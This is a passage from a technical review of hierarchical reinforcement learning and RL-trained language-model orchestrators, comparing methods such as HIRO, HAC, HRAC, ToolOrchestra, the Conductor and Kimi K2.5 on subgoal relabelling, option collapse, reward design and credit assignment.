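where $r$ is the task reward for the step and $s'$ is the next state. When $t=1$, the value of the manager's next subgoal takes the place of $V_{t-1}$. The algorithm can learn $Q_t$ from any recorded movement, and then look up the movement that today's worker would make towards the doorway. This works only if the records include movements like that one. If no worker has ever stepped into the doorway, the estimate is a guess from similar situations.

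On Ant Fall, Liu and Jing reached a 32.8% success rate after 10 million steps, compared with 9.6% for their own version of HIRO. With five runs each, the 95% interval for the difference is 8.8 to 39.2 percentage points. Their method also kept some relabelling, which often hurt performance. On one robot-arm task with sparse rewards, turning it off raised the success rate from 32.4% to 96.1%.

Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) relabels more simply than HIRO. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) replace the manager's subgoal with whatever state the worker reached. If the manager asks for the doorway and the worker ends up by the wall, the transition is recorded as a successful request for the wall. This record, called a hindsight action transition, looks like what a perfect worker would have produced if asked for the wall, so the manager trains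 as though its worker were already competent. Unlike HIRO's labels, these don't need recalculating as the worker changes.

Relabelling needs a reward that doesn't depend on how the worker reached a state. HAC meets this condition by giving the manager −1 for each subgoal that doesn't complete the task and 0 for the one that does. If the worker could also collect rewards along the way, relabelling would mislead the manager. In Liu and Jing's example, two workers reach the same place, one with 1 point and the other with 10, and HAC would treat their records as interchangeable.

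Levy and colleagues report that HAC clearly outperformed HIRO on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, moving a robot arm and walking the ant to a target. But HAC, unlike HIRO, also relabels the worker's own goals, which helps when rewards are rare, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the manager's relabelling. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) reports a narrower test on a U-shaped Ant Maze, comparing different kinds of relabelling within one method. HIRO's and HAC's relabelling both sped up learning, and HIRO's did better.

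HAC's relabelling also doesn't account for changes in timing. In the game Platforms, the agent has to set a platform moving at the right moment to ride it later. As the worker gets faster, it reaches the same subgoal sooner, and the platform is no longer where the manager's plan needs it to be. Gürtler and colleagues found that some HAC runs solved the game and then lost the solution as the worker improved. They addressed this with timed subgoals, which specify both a state and the number of steps until the worker should reach it. The worker earns its reward only if it is in that state at that step. With timed subgoals, success on Platforms reached about 86%, compared with about 40% for HAC. In a simulated tennis task, HAC's success rate fell after about 1.5 million steps because its worker had become too fast for the manager's short sequences of subgoals.

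### Keeping subgoals within reach

A manager that assumes its worker is perfect may set subgoals the worker can't reach. The relabelled records in Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC) contain only places the worker reached, so the manager can't learn from them that a subgoal on the far side of a building is too far away.

Levy and colleagues therefore test some of the subgoals (30% in their experiments). During a test, the worker follows its current policy without the random variation it normally adds to explore. If it misses the subgoal within $H$ steps, the manager gets a penalty of $-H$. Subgoals that no worker could reach in time end up with a value near $-H$, while those the current worker reaches reliably are hardly affected.

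The doorway falls in between. Take $H=10$, and suppose that ordinary records of reaching the doorway are worth −2 to the manager. A hundred requests to a worker with a 30% success rate produce about 30 such records. They also produce about 30 tests, of which the worker fails 21. The average value is then

$$\frac{30\times(-2)+21\times(-10)}{51}\approx-5.3.$$

With a 90% success rate it rises to about −2.3. If the detour is worth around −4, the manager starts with the detour and later switches, as it should. But the old penalties stay in the replay memory for a while, so testing brings back some of the problem that relabelling had removed.

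Levy and colleagues tried two other versions. Without tests, managers learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach, and gave them high values. When every miss was penalized, including misses caused by the worker's random exploration, managers became too cautious and set subgoals very close by. Both versions performed much worse. The second is probably more relevant to orchestrators, which seldom know whether a subagent failed through inability or bad luck.

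A manager can also avoid unreachable subgoals by staying close to home. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, define the distance $d$ between two states as the smallest expected number of steps that any policy would need to get from one to the other. If the manager sets a new subgoal every $k$ steps, their method, HRAC, subtracts a penalty proportional to

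$$\max\left(\frac{d}{k}-1,\;0\right).$$

HRAC does not penalize the manager for subgoals within $k$ steps, but beyond that the penalty grows with distance. Zhang and colleagues prove that this penalty does not reduce the best achievable performance if the world is deterministic and the worker is optimal, because the manager can replace any distant subgoal with a nearer one on the same path. Neither condition holds during training, when workers are far from optimal, so the experiments matter more than the proof. HRAC learned faster and scored higher than HIRO on four of five tasks and did about equally well on the fifth. It also beat a version that, like HAC, gave the manager a negative reward for setting distant subgoals.

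*State-Conditioned Adversarial Subgoal Generation* (Wang, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2022) trains the manager against a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the manager's new subgoals apart from HIRO-style relabelled ones, which match what the worker has done. The manager learns both to earn task reward and to fool the discriminator, so its subgoals move towards what the current worker can do. After 5 million steps, this method, called SAGA, succeeded on 72% of Ant Push runs and 47% of Ant Fall runs, compared with 6% and 11% for HRAC and 0% and 1% for HIRO.

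Srivastava and Jerath's S3 adds a preference for subgoals with predictable results. They describe a manager that is unsure whether its worker can squeeze through a narrow doorway but confident that it can reach a nearby hallway junction. Both are reachable, and S3 favours the junction. A neural network learns to predict the spread of places where the worker might land after each subgoal. The manager's extra reward comes from a score,

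$$\Phi=-\beta\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t),$$

which is the total variance of the landing state, multiplied by a weight $\beta$ and made negative. The manager gets the change in this score from one subgoal to the next, so most of the extra reward cancels out over a run. In theory, S3 therefore speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, and a fully trained manager would still choose the doorway once it was worth more.

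S3 was added to HRAC, so comparing the two shows what the new reward contributes. On Ant Fall, S3 reached 37.4% success after 5 million steps, while HRAC scored 0% and HIRO 5.9%. On Ant Push and Ant Maze, S3 did about as well as HRAC. Srivastava and Jerath argue that predictability matters most where a small error can't be undone, such as dropping the block into the chasm at the wrong angle.

However, a worker's results can be predictable and still bad. Suppose the worker either gets through the doorway or stops at a fixed spot a distance $D$ away. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the variance of its landing place is $p(1-p)D^2$, which is the same whether it succeeds 95% or 5% of the time. The manager would have to learn from the task reward which kind of worker it has.

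### How far to trust the scores

Four of these papers report HIRO's success rates on Ant Push and Ant Fall, and the rates vary enormously between them.

| Source | Training steps | HIRO on Ant Push | HIRO on Ant Fall | New method on Ant Push | New method on Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nachum and colleagues | 10 million | 92% | 66% | – | – |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 million | 0% | 1% | 72% | 47% |
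| Srivastava and Jerath | 5 million | 13% | 6% | 19% | 37% |
| Liu and Jing | 10 million | 0% | 10% | 14% | 33% |

Each new method beat HIRO in its designers' own tests, but none matched HIRO's original scores. Shorter training and differences in how researchers measured success may each explain part of the gap. For example, Nachum and colleagues reported results for the best policy found during training, while Wang and colleagues reported results for the final one.

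Success also varies widely from run to run. In Srivastava and Jerath's experiment, HRAC's average success rate of 18.0% on Ant Push comes from five runs and has a standard error of 18.0 points, so one run must have succeeded about 90% of the time and the other four never. The experiments give fairly good evidence that managers learn better when their training accounts for the worker's changing ability, but they don't reliably rank the methods.

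### Whether the worker still gets practice

None of these experiments measured how well the worker could reach subgoals that the manager had stopped setting, so each method's effect on neglected skills is inferred from how the method works.

HAC's hindsight action transitions probably put the most pressure on the worker to improve. A manager that assumed a perfect worker would value the doorway at $0.99^{10}$, or about 0.90, and the detour at 0.78. It would choose the doorway from the start, fail seven times out of ten, and give the worker plenty of practice. HAC's worker can also learn from its failures. Training adds copies of each attempt in which the goal is changed to a place the worker reached, so a miss beside the doorway still teaches it how to get to that spot. These two kinds of relabelling could correct the worker's weakness, though only after many failures. Subgoal testing reduces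 the number of failures but gives the worker less practice.

HIRO and HRAC are closer to neutral. HIRO's relabelling stops old failures from counting against the doorway, but it doesn't encourage the manager to try the doorway again. HRAC measures distance by the number of steps the best policy would need, and estimates it from the paths of every version of the worker so far in training. A single quick trip through the doorway may therefore keep it among the permitted subgoals, even if the current worker usually fails to get through.

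SAGA and S3 are the most likely to leave the weakness uncorrected. SAGA steers the manager towards what the worker already does, and S3 steers it away from subgoals that the worker reaches only some of the time. Either way, the worker would practise the doorway less when it most needed the practice. However, Wang and colleagues say their method is meant to limit the harm to exploration, and the worker might still improve at doorways by practising similar movements elsewhere.

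An experiment by Nachum and colleagues supports the idea that workers improve at what their managers ask of them. They trained a worker on random subgoals for 2 million steps, froze it, and then trained only the manager. On the harder navigation tasks, the frozen worker did worse than one that kept learning, and they attributed this to the different skills needed at each stage. The frozen worker did better on Ant Gather, where the ant collects apples and the same movements work throughout.

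### Managers that end up using one option

Managers can neglect workers much more when the workers are options. Option-critic, a 2017 algorithm by Pierre-Luc Bacon, Jean Harb and Doina Precup, uses only the task reward to learn the options and, at the same time, the policy that chooses among them. Nachum and colleagues note that such methods often end up with a single option that runs for the whole task, or with options that stop after every step. Both outcomes leave little of the hierarchy and are called option collapse, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists as a common problem.

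A single option can take over through a feedback loop in which a slight early advantage gets it chosen more often, and the extra practice makes it better still. The greedy orchestrator in the previous section was wrong about subagent B, which succeeded 80% of the time regardless of how often it was used. Here, a manager's low estimate of a neglected option may be accurate, because the option has had too little practice to become good. A few extra trials would only confirm that estimate, so the option needs enough trials to learn from.

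Researchers usually respond by adding training terms that reward variety among options or penalize switching between them. But using many different options doesn't mean that each one works well. Liu and Jing (2026), in *When Do Options Help?*, studied option-critic on a grid of four connected rooms, small enough to calculate the best actions in every cell. They counted an option as failing in a cell if it had settled on an action that no optimal policy would take there.

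In one version of the task, a single option failed in 59.0% of cells. With eight options, the average option still failed in 59.4% of cells, but the options failed in different places, so all eight failed in only 3.9%. The additional options cut the expected time to reach the goal from about 960 steps to 221, even though in 42.7% of cells the manager preferred a failing option when a working one was available.

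The options failed because they had stopped exploring. The original settings multiply each early sign of success by 250 before it affects an option's choices, so one lucky success can push an action's probability above 99.9%, and the option then almost never tries anything else. The greedy orchestrator makes much the same mistake, but here it happens inside the worker, so more exploration by the manager wouldn't fix it.

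Liu and Jing also tested a repair. They trained agents with a single option for 500 episodes, copied them, and made one copy take a random action 10% of the time for the next 500. They then tested both copies without the random actions. Across five versions of the task, the unchanged copies needed an average of 307 steps to reach the goal and the repaired ones needed 55. The repair helped in all 350 pairs. With eight options, it made the agents slightly slower, at 60 steps instead of 56, because the extra options had already made up for most of the weakness.

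This is the clearest measured case here of a hierarchy compensating for a weakness its designers could have fixed. The grid is tiny and option-critic's settings are extreme, but Liu and Jing found the same pattern in neural networks with less extreme settings, where exploration again made one option enough.

### What doesn't carry over to language-model agents

The workers in these experiments usually train on the subgoals their managers set, but most language-model subagents don't learn from the tasks an orchestrator gives them. If the research assistant keeps sending tables to the table reader, it gets more wrong figures, and the table reader gets no better at reading headers unless its developers collect the failures and train it on them. Without that training, an orchestrator that treated a weak subagent as already competent, as HAC's manager treats its worker, would get the failures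 without the subagent improving.

HAC and HIRO also require an accurate record of what the worker did. In a simulator, the algorithm can read the ant's exact position and record it as the place the worker reached. An orchestrator that gets back a wrong spending figure may be unable to tell that it's wrong, so it can't relabel the result as a success at something else.

Finally, the ant's worker doesn't report its own abilities, so its manager learns what the worker can do only from where the ant ends up. A language-model subagent can tell the orchestrator its chance of success before it starts, which could prevent many failed trials if the estimate is accurate. These experiments provide no evidence about the effect of inaccurate estimates.

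## Language-model orchestrators trained by reinforcement learning

Most researchers who train language-model orchestrators avoid the changing-worker problem by freezing the subagents. In the library example, training could teach the orchestrator that the coding agent is better on average than the table reader. Training could also teach the orchestrator which tables the table reader handles well. Either lesson raises the score, but an orchestrator that has learned only which agent is better on average will stop using the table reader even where the table reader is the best choice.

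### How an outcome reward changes delegation

Several of the systems below use group-relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The orchestrator attempts the same task several times, and each attempt earns one reward $R_i$ at the end. Its advantage is the distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes every decision the orchestrator made in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative. A cap keeps each update small.

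Suppose an orchestrator makes eight attempts at a task. Four use agent A, and three of those succeed. The other four use agent B, and one succeeds. If a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure has an advantage of −1. The advantages add up to +2 for A and −2 for B.

To turn this into a change in behaviour, let the orchestrator choose A with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and let $\theta$ start at 0, which gives each agent an even chance. An attempt with A pushes $\theta$ by half its advantage, and an attempt with B pushes it by minus half. The average push is

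$$\frac{0.5\times2+(-0.5)\times(-2)}{8}=0.25.$$

With a step size of 1, the probability of choosing A rises from 50% to 56%.

The calculation doesn't account for why B failed. The orchestrator may have given B worse instructions or used it in worse plans, or B may simply have been unlucky. Even if both agents succeeded half the time, one of them would be at least two successes ahead in 29% of such groups. Luck averages out over thousands of groups, but the effect of bad instructions doesn't if the orchestrator keeps writing them.

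Advantages within a group also sum to zero. If all eight attempts use A, the pushes for and against choosing A cancel out, and the group provides no evidence about B. This happens in 43% of groups when the orchestrator chooses A 90% of the time, and in 92% of groups when it chooses A 99% of the time. So unless the developers force some variety, an early preference can become hard to reverse, much as it did for the greedy orchestrator with its tally.

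### Learning to choose from descriptions and prices

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to solve problems with the help of other models and tools. The trained model, Orchestrator-8B, can call web search, a code interpreter, specialist coding and mathematics models, and general models up to GPT-5. It alternates between reasoning and tool calls for up to 50 turns.

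The orchestrator learns what the models can do from short written descriptions. To produce each description, the researchers had the model attempt ten sampled training tasks, then had another language model summarise the tasks, attempts and results. According to its description, Qwen3-32B is strong in mathematics and biology, has trouble with exact chemical nomenclature, and sometimes gets parameters wrong when calling functions. The orchestrator can therefore avoid giving it tasks that require exact chemical names without having seen it fail. But if only two of the ten tasks involved chemistry, the warning about nomenclature is based on just two results.

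The reward combines success, cost and the user's preferences. For each attempt, Su and colleagues list the number of calls to each tool, whether the answer was right, the money spent and the time taken, with minus signs on money and time. They then rescale each entry so that the lowest value in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $\tilde M$ is the rescaled list and $P$ holds the user's weights, each between 0 and 1, the reward is

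$$R=\begin{cases}\tilde M\cdot P & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a user gives accuracy a weight of 1, cost a weight of 0.5 and everything else 0, and the attempts in a group cost between 5 and 25 cents. A correct answer earns 1.5 if it cost 5 cents, 1.25 if it cost 15 and 1 if it cost 25. A wrong answer earns nothing, regardless of its cost.

When every attempt in a group succeeds, the accuracy entries are equal, so the rule sets them to zero. Only cost, time and tool preferences then separate the attempts, so on easy tasks the reward favours cheap subagents. Tool preferences can also reward unnecessary calls. One sample user has confidential files and wants the orchestrator to use local search and locally hosted models. Because the list counts calls, a correct attempt with six local searches earns more than one that found the answer in two.

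The developers also gave each training task a random subset of the tools and varied the prices at random, so the orchestrator can't rely on always calling GPT-5, which may be missing. The training tasks came from a public set of reasoning questions and about 4,000 synthetic tasks, from which the developers had dropped any that models failed in all eight tries.

They tested the result on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions; FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; and τ²-Bench, which simulates customer service. The costs below are averages over the first two tests. All the scores come from a comparison of 2025 models and don't show the current state of the art.

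| Orchestrator | Can delegate to models | Humanity's Last Exam | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost per task (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | No | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No | 19.8 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 76.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Yes | 34.6 | 72.8 | 76.8 | 52.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 4.7 | 26.5 | 40.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 |
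| Orchestrator-8B | Yes | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 |

GPT-5 performed much worse when it could also delegate to other models. On an average task it called GPT-5-mini 5.6 times, another copy of GPT-5 2.7 times, and other models almost never. Su and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards models from its own family. That may be part of it, but in a pilot study with the same prompt template, the instructions also asked for the best results at the lowest cost. GPT-5 may have given too much weight to cost, since its costs fell by 41%. Claude Opus 4.1 and the untrained Qwen3-8B instead called GPT-5 about six times per task, the same kind of over-selection that routers show.

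The last two rows are the most useful to compare, because Orchestrator-8B is Qwen3-8B after training. Its scores rose by 6.5 to 7.9 points and its costs fell by two-thirds. Orchestrator-8B called GPT-5 only 1.6 times per task, GPT-5-mini 1.7 times and Qwen3-32B 1.3 times.

The call counts don't show whether the orchestrator has learned specific weaknesses, because they are averages over all three tests and a good fixed mixture of models could produce them. In a more informative test, Su and colleagues replaced the callable models with others that the orchestrator hadn't met in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemma-3-27B, and wrote new descriptions in the same way. Orchestrator-8B scored 22.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, against 12.6 for the untrained Qwen3-8B and 17.8 for the best rival. On FRAMES it scored 73.8, against 34.9 for Qwen3-8B.

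The orchestrator can't have memorized the failures of models it had never called. The researchers conclude that it inferred their strengths and weaknesses from the descriptions, but they didn't test it with the descriptions removed or swapped. Training may instead have taught it habits that help with any set of models, such as searching before it calls a model or trying a second model when an answer looks doubtful. The experiment is good evidence that the orchestrator makes better choices on average, but only suggestive evidence that it matches tasks to particular weaknesses.

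### Learning from numbered workers

An orchestrator can also learn about its subagents without descriptions of them. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) at Sakana AI trained a 7-billion-parameter model, the Conductor, to direct seven workers labelled only Model 0, Model 1 and so on. The workers included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several smaller open models. Apart from hints in four example plans, the Conductor could learn about the workers only from the rewards.

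The Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps before any worker starts. For each step, it chooses a worker, writes an instruction and specifies whether the worker can read the earlier results. In one case, the Conductor had Model 2 devise an algorithm for counting certain stretches of an array, then had Model 0 read that answer and write the program. A plan earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, 0.5 if it is wrong and 0 if the software can't parse the plan. The Conductor trained on a set of 960 problems, making 64 attempts at each problem sampled.

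The Conductor learned to match some workers to specific roles. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, its best plans had Gemini and Claude plan and GPT-5 write the final code. Early in training, it had also tried GPT-5 as the planner, with much worse results. On several problems from BigCodeBench, another programming test, GPT-5 did not follow the strict output format when it was the final checker, and the plan succeeded when a much smaller model did the checking instead. An orchestrator that chose workers only by overall performance would not have made that change. These are examples the researchers picked, so they don't show how often the Conductor made such choices.

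The ablations, in which the researchers remove or replace one part of the system at a time, give a broader picture.

| System | LiveCodeBench | AIME 2025 | BigCodeBench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 82.9 | 90.8 | 32.8 | 82.3 |
| Conductor | 83.9 | 93.3 | 37.9 | 87.5 |
| Conductor with GPT-5 as every worker | – | 93.3 | 33.5 | 82.6 |
| Untrained GPT-5 directing three workers | 67.4 | 93.3 | 33.1 | 86.4 |
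| Untrained GPT-5 directing all seven | 50.9 | 76.7 | 34.5 | 77.8 |

When GPT-5 filled every worker role, the Conductor lost no points on AIME, a mathematics competition where GPT-5 was the strongest worker. It lost 4.4 points on BigCodeBench and 4.9 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where other workers were better. So mixing workers helps mainly where GPT-5 is weaker than the others.

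Knowing only which single model is best on each of these four tests would be enough to get about half of the Conductor's advantage over GPT-5. A user who picked that model for each test would average 74.0, compared with 72.2 for GPT-5 alone and 75.6 for the Conductor. The rest of the advantage would have to come from choosing between models within a test, combining their work or giving them better instructions.

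As in the experiments by Su and colleagues, GPT-5 without training as an orchestrator did worse when it had more models to choose from. It sometimes had a small open model check the final answer, and that model spoiled the format. Even with only the three strongest workers, it scored 15 points lower on LiveCodeBench than GPT-5 working alone. The Conductor scored one point higher than GPT-5 alone, so on this test training mostly taught it to avoid making the results worse.

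To measure the value of the Conductor's instructions, Nielsen and colleagues retrained it to choose only the workers and what each could read, and gave every worker the same instruction, "Solve the user question". In a setting with short outputs, its LiveCodeBench score fell from 64.3 to 58.6, while its scores on three tests with simpler questions fell by less than a point. A 3-billion-parameter Conductor learned to choose workers in the same proportions as the larger one but scored lower, which the researchers attribute to its instructions. In one example, it told the first worker to hide its reasoning, which left the next worker with little to check.

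This makes it harder to judge which subagents are weak. An orchestrator that writes poor instructions may get bad results from a worker that another orchestrator could use well, and it would then learn in training to avoid that worker.

Knowledge stored in the orchestrator's weights is also harder to update than a description. If the provider of Model 2 fixes a fault, the Conductor needs new training or some other evidence before it changes its plans. Two extensions reduce this problem. In one, Nielsen and colleagues briefly trained the Conductor with random subsets of the workers, so that it had to use models it normally ignored. The Conductor then outscored Claude Sonnet 4 by almost 10% using only open models.

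In the other extension, the Conductor reads the final answer from its first plan and can then write a second plan. On BigCodeBench, which wasn't part of its training, it shifted work from GPT-5 to Claude and Gemini in the second round, and its score rose from 37.8 to 40.0. The researchers interpret the shift as the Conductor recognising GPT-5's poor performance, but it could also be a habit of trying a different worker the second time. A test where GPT-5 is the strongest worker would help separate these explanations, since a Conductor that recognises poor performance should keep using GPT-5 there.

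### Training a swarm of frozen copies

The best-documented commercial example is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that can create subagents while it works and run many of them in parallel. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other industrial system whose developers had disclosed training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. Moonshot AI has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

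According to *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the subagents are frozen earlier versions of the model. Training treats their outputs as observations from the environment, like web pages or test results, and updates only the orchestrator. The developers chose this partly because they couldn't tell from the final outcome which agent deserved credit, and partly because training the orchestrator and subagents together is unstable. To save computing power, they began with small subagents and later moved to larger ones.

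The reward has three parts:

$$r=\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training.

The reward for creating subagents is meant to prevent *serial collapse*, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. Suppose it succeeds on 60% of tasks alone but, because it still divides work badly, on only 50% with subagents. With the outcome reward alone, it would stop delegating before it learned to do it well. A bonus of 0.2 raises the average reward for delegating to 0.7, compared with 0.6 for working alone, so the orchestrator keeps practicing. If practice raises its success rate with subagents to 75%, delegating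 remains the better choice without the bonus. If the rate stays at 50%, the orchestrator goes back to working alone once the bonus falls below 0.1.

But this bonus encourages *spurious parallelism*, in which the orchestrator spawns many subagents without dividing the task usefully. The reward for finished subtasks discourages this, but an orchestrator can raise its completion rate by handing out trivial subtasks, and a finished subtask may still be wrong. Fading out both extra rewards makes the final policy depend on the outcome.

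Training also limits the number of critical steps, which measures how long the work takes when subagents run side by side:

$$\sum_{t}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}+\max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

For each stage $t$, the formula adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If three subagents take 10, 10 and 40 steps and the orchestrator takes one, the total is 41. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, the total is 21. Adding a fourth subagent doesn't lower the total unless it shortens the longest job.

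On broad web searches, the swarm raised K2.5's F1 score, which combines the share of correct items it found with the share of its items that were correct, from 72.8% with a single agent to 79.0%. The swarm was also up to 4.5 times faster than the single agent. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of training from the benefit of having subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026), which tests models as swarm orchestrators, found that K2.5 kept more subagents running at once than any other model. But its time saving from parallel work was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer. This suggests that some of K2.5's extra parallelism isn't useful.

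Later Kimi models appear to use the same basic design. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes frozen subagents and a reward for the final result, parallelism and completed subtasks. It defines serial collapse slightly differently, as handing everything to one subagent. Kimi's *Agent Swarm*, for the newer K3 model, names the same training method and allows up to 300 subagents, compared with 100 in K2.5. The shared name doesn't show whether the developers changed the weights or terms of the reward.

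None of this is evidence that the orchestrator learns the weaknesses of particular subagents. The subagents are copies of one model, so they differ mainly in their instructions and have mostly the same faults. K2.5 seems to have learned when to divide a task and how evenly. It may also have learned to avoid subtasks that the frozen copies can't finish, but the published scores don't measure that separately.

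### When both agents learn together

Joint training can lead one agent to do almost nothing. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, studied ReMA, a system in which a planning agent sets out the steps for solving a mathematics problem and a reasoning agent carries them out. The two take turns and receive the same outcome reward. After training, the reasoning agent often gave a blank response or repeated the plan, and the planning agent did the mathematics itself.

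The researchers measured each turn's influence by blocking the model's attention to that turn and comparing its predictions for the next turn with and without the block. They defined influence as the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. In the untrained system, both agents had substantial influence. During ReMA's training, the reasoning agent's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planning agent's grew.

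An agent whose output barely affects what follows can't be contributing much. But influential output isn't always useful, since a misleading answer can also be very influential.

On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the system scored 75.0 before training and 74.4 after it, so the scores alone gave little sign that the reasoning agent had become less influential. Telling the agents not to give trivial responses raised the score to 75.6 and restored some of the reasoning agent's influence, but not all of it.

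Zhang and colleagues attribute lazy agents to a training objective that divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns. Suppose two attempts succeed with the same advantage, one in two turns and the other in six. Each turn gets a weight of 1/2 in the short attempt and 1/6 in the long one, so the early decisions that led to the short attempt get three times the reinforcement. Attempts with a lazy agent tend to be short, so training favours them.

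The researchers argue that this bias also protects short attempts that fail. Their formula implies the opposite, because dividing a negative advantage by a smaller number gives a larger penalty. The bias should therefore encourage laziness only where short attempts succeed often enough. This bias probably isn't the whole explanation, and removing the division didn't fully fix the problem in their experiments.

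Their remedy adds two signals. One gives more credit to turns with more influence, and averages that influence over similar turns in different attempts so that the estimate doesn't depend on one choice of words. The other teaches the reasoning agent when to discard its earlier answers and start again, by rewarding it if hiding those answers makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

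With a 7-billion-parameter model, the repaired system averaged 58.4 across seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0 for ReMA and 55.1 for a single agent trained with GRPO. Restoring the division by turns lowered the score on one set of olympiad problems from 52.3 to 47.9, and leaving out the influence signal lowered it to 45.3. The repaired system trained steadily, while ReMA's reward collapsed to zero after about 150 steps.

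The two agents in this experiment were the same model with different instructions, so when the planning agent took over the work, it routed around an agent as capable at mathematics as itself. Freezing the subagents prevents them from becoming lazy in this way, but an orchestrator can still learn to stop using them, as the developers of Kimi K2.5 found.

### Crediting one decision at a time, or two together

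Ordinary GRPO gives the same credit to every decision in an attempt, so it can penalize a good choice of subagent when the plan was bad. In *E³-ORCH*, Liu and colleagues reduce this problem by branching runs at single decisions. Their orchestrator works towards one intermediate goal at a time, and for each goal it writes a plan that assigns subtasks to frozen subagents. Training can branch at the choice of goal or at the plan.

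If $k$ of the $n$ runs that follow a decision succeed, the reward for success is the probability that a draw from $\text{Beta}(k+1,\,n-k+1)$ exceeds a draw from $\text{Beta}(1,\,n+1)$. The first distribution is the decision's Beta tally, and the second is the tally it would have if every run had failed. One success in one run gives 0.83, two in four give 0.92 and four in four give 0.996. The reward is therefore higher for decisions with more evidence behind them, but it differs little between a decision that works half the time and one that always works. A separate reward compares the cost of each decision with that of the alternatives at the same branching point.

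Replacing the branches with ordinary separate attempts lowered scores by 3.5 to 4.2 points, depending on the type of task. Replacing the Beta reward with a plain success rate lowered them by 1.7 to 3.3 points. Without the cost reward, scores fell by 0.7 to 1.7 points and the subagents used 24% to 82% more tokens.

The orchestrator's choices during training are the clearest evidence that it learned more than how well each subagent performs on average. It could call a weaker, cheaper subagent or a stronger, more expensive one, both of which had neutral names. The weaker subagent's share of calls rose from 59% to 75% on a set of mathematics problems and from 62% to 77% on GAIA, the set of general-assistant tasks. Its share fell from 55% to 32% on ALFWorld, where an agent carries out household tasks in a simulated home. A general preference for one subagent could not have produced changes in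 both directions.

Liu and colleagues say that the orchestrator allocates work according to difficulty and the subagents' profiles. Difficulty can't be the full explanation, because the orchestrator shifted towards the cheaper subagent on both mathematics problems and GAIA tasks, even though their system solved about 90% of the mathematics problems but only about 20% of the GAIA tasks with its basic subagents. Perhaps the stronger subagent also failed on most GAIA tasks, so the orchestrator chose by cost. The shifts show that the orchestrator learned to treat whole types of task differently, but not that it could identify the particular household tasks that the weaker subagent would fail.

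Even a fair comparison of single decisions can miss a good pair of decisions. Suppose an orchestrator usually has a generalist read a whole document and answer, and succeeds 60% of the time. It could give the reading to an evidence finder or the answering to an analyst, but either change alone would lower its success rate to 50%. Making both changes would raise it to 90%. The separate effects add up to a loss of 20 points, but the two changes together gain 30, so the interaction between them contributes 50 points.

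If the orchestrator tries each change 10% of the time, independently, choosing the evidence finder succeeds in

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.9=54\%$$

of attempts, and keeping the generalist's reading succeeds in $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.5=59\%$. Training will therefore discourage the evidence finder, and by the same calculation the analyst. Only if it already tried each change more than 20% of the time would the pair start to win.

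Liu and Xiong designed a method that gives credit to pairs of decisions as well as single ones. For each decision $t$, let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of the chosen action divided by the old one. The usual objective sums terms that each contain one factor $\rho_t-1$. Theirs also includes the product $(\rho_s-1)(\rho_t-1)$ for every earlier decision $s$, so it can detect an improvement that requires both decisions to change. They prove that leaving out interactions can lose half of the possible gain.

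In the main experiments, the subagents were all Qwen2.5-7B in different roles, such as evidence finder, analyst and checker. Removing the pair terms lowered accuracy by 17.3 points on a long-input version of MBPP, a set of short programming problems, and by 7.2 points on a similar version of HumanEval. It also increased token use. Removing them had only a small effect on accuracy on most other tasks, and no effect on one set of mathematics problems.

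The analyst in their system behaved like the one in the example. Adding it alone lowered the score on every benchmark, but adding it after the evidence finder raised the score. Orchestrators trained on single decisions never selected the analyst, while those trained on pairs used it in all seven runs on questions and mathematics. An orchestrator can thus avoid a subagent because of a weakness in the plan around it. Someone who read only the orchestrator's call record would probably conclude that the analyst itself was weak.

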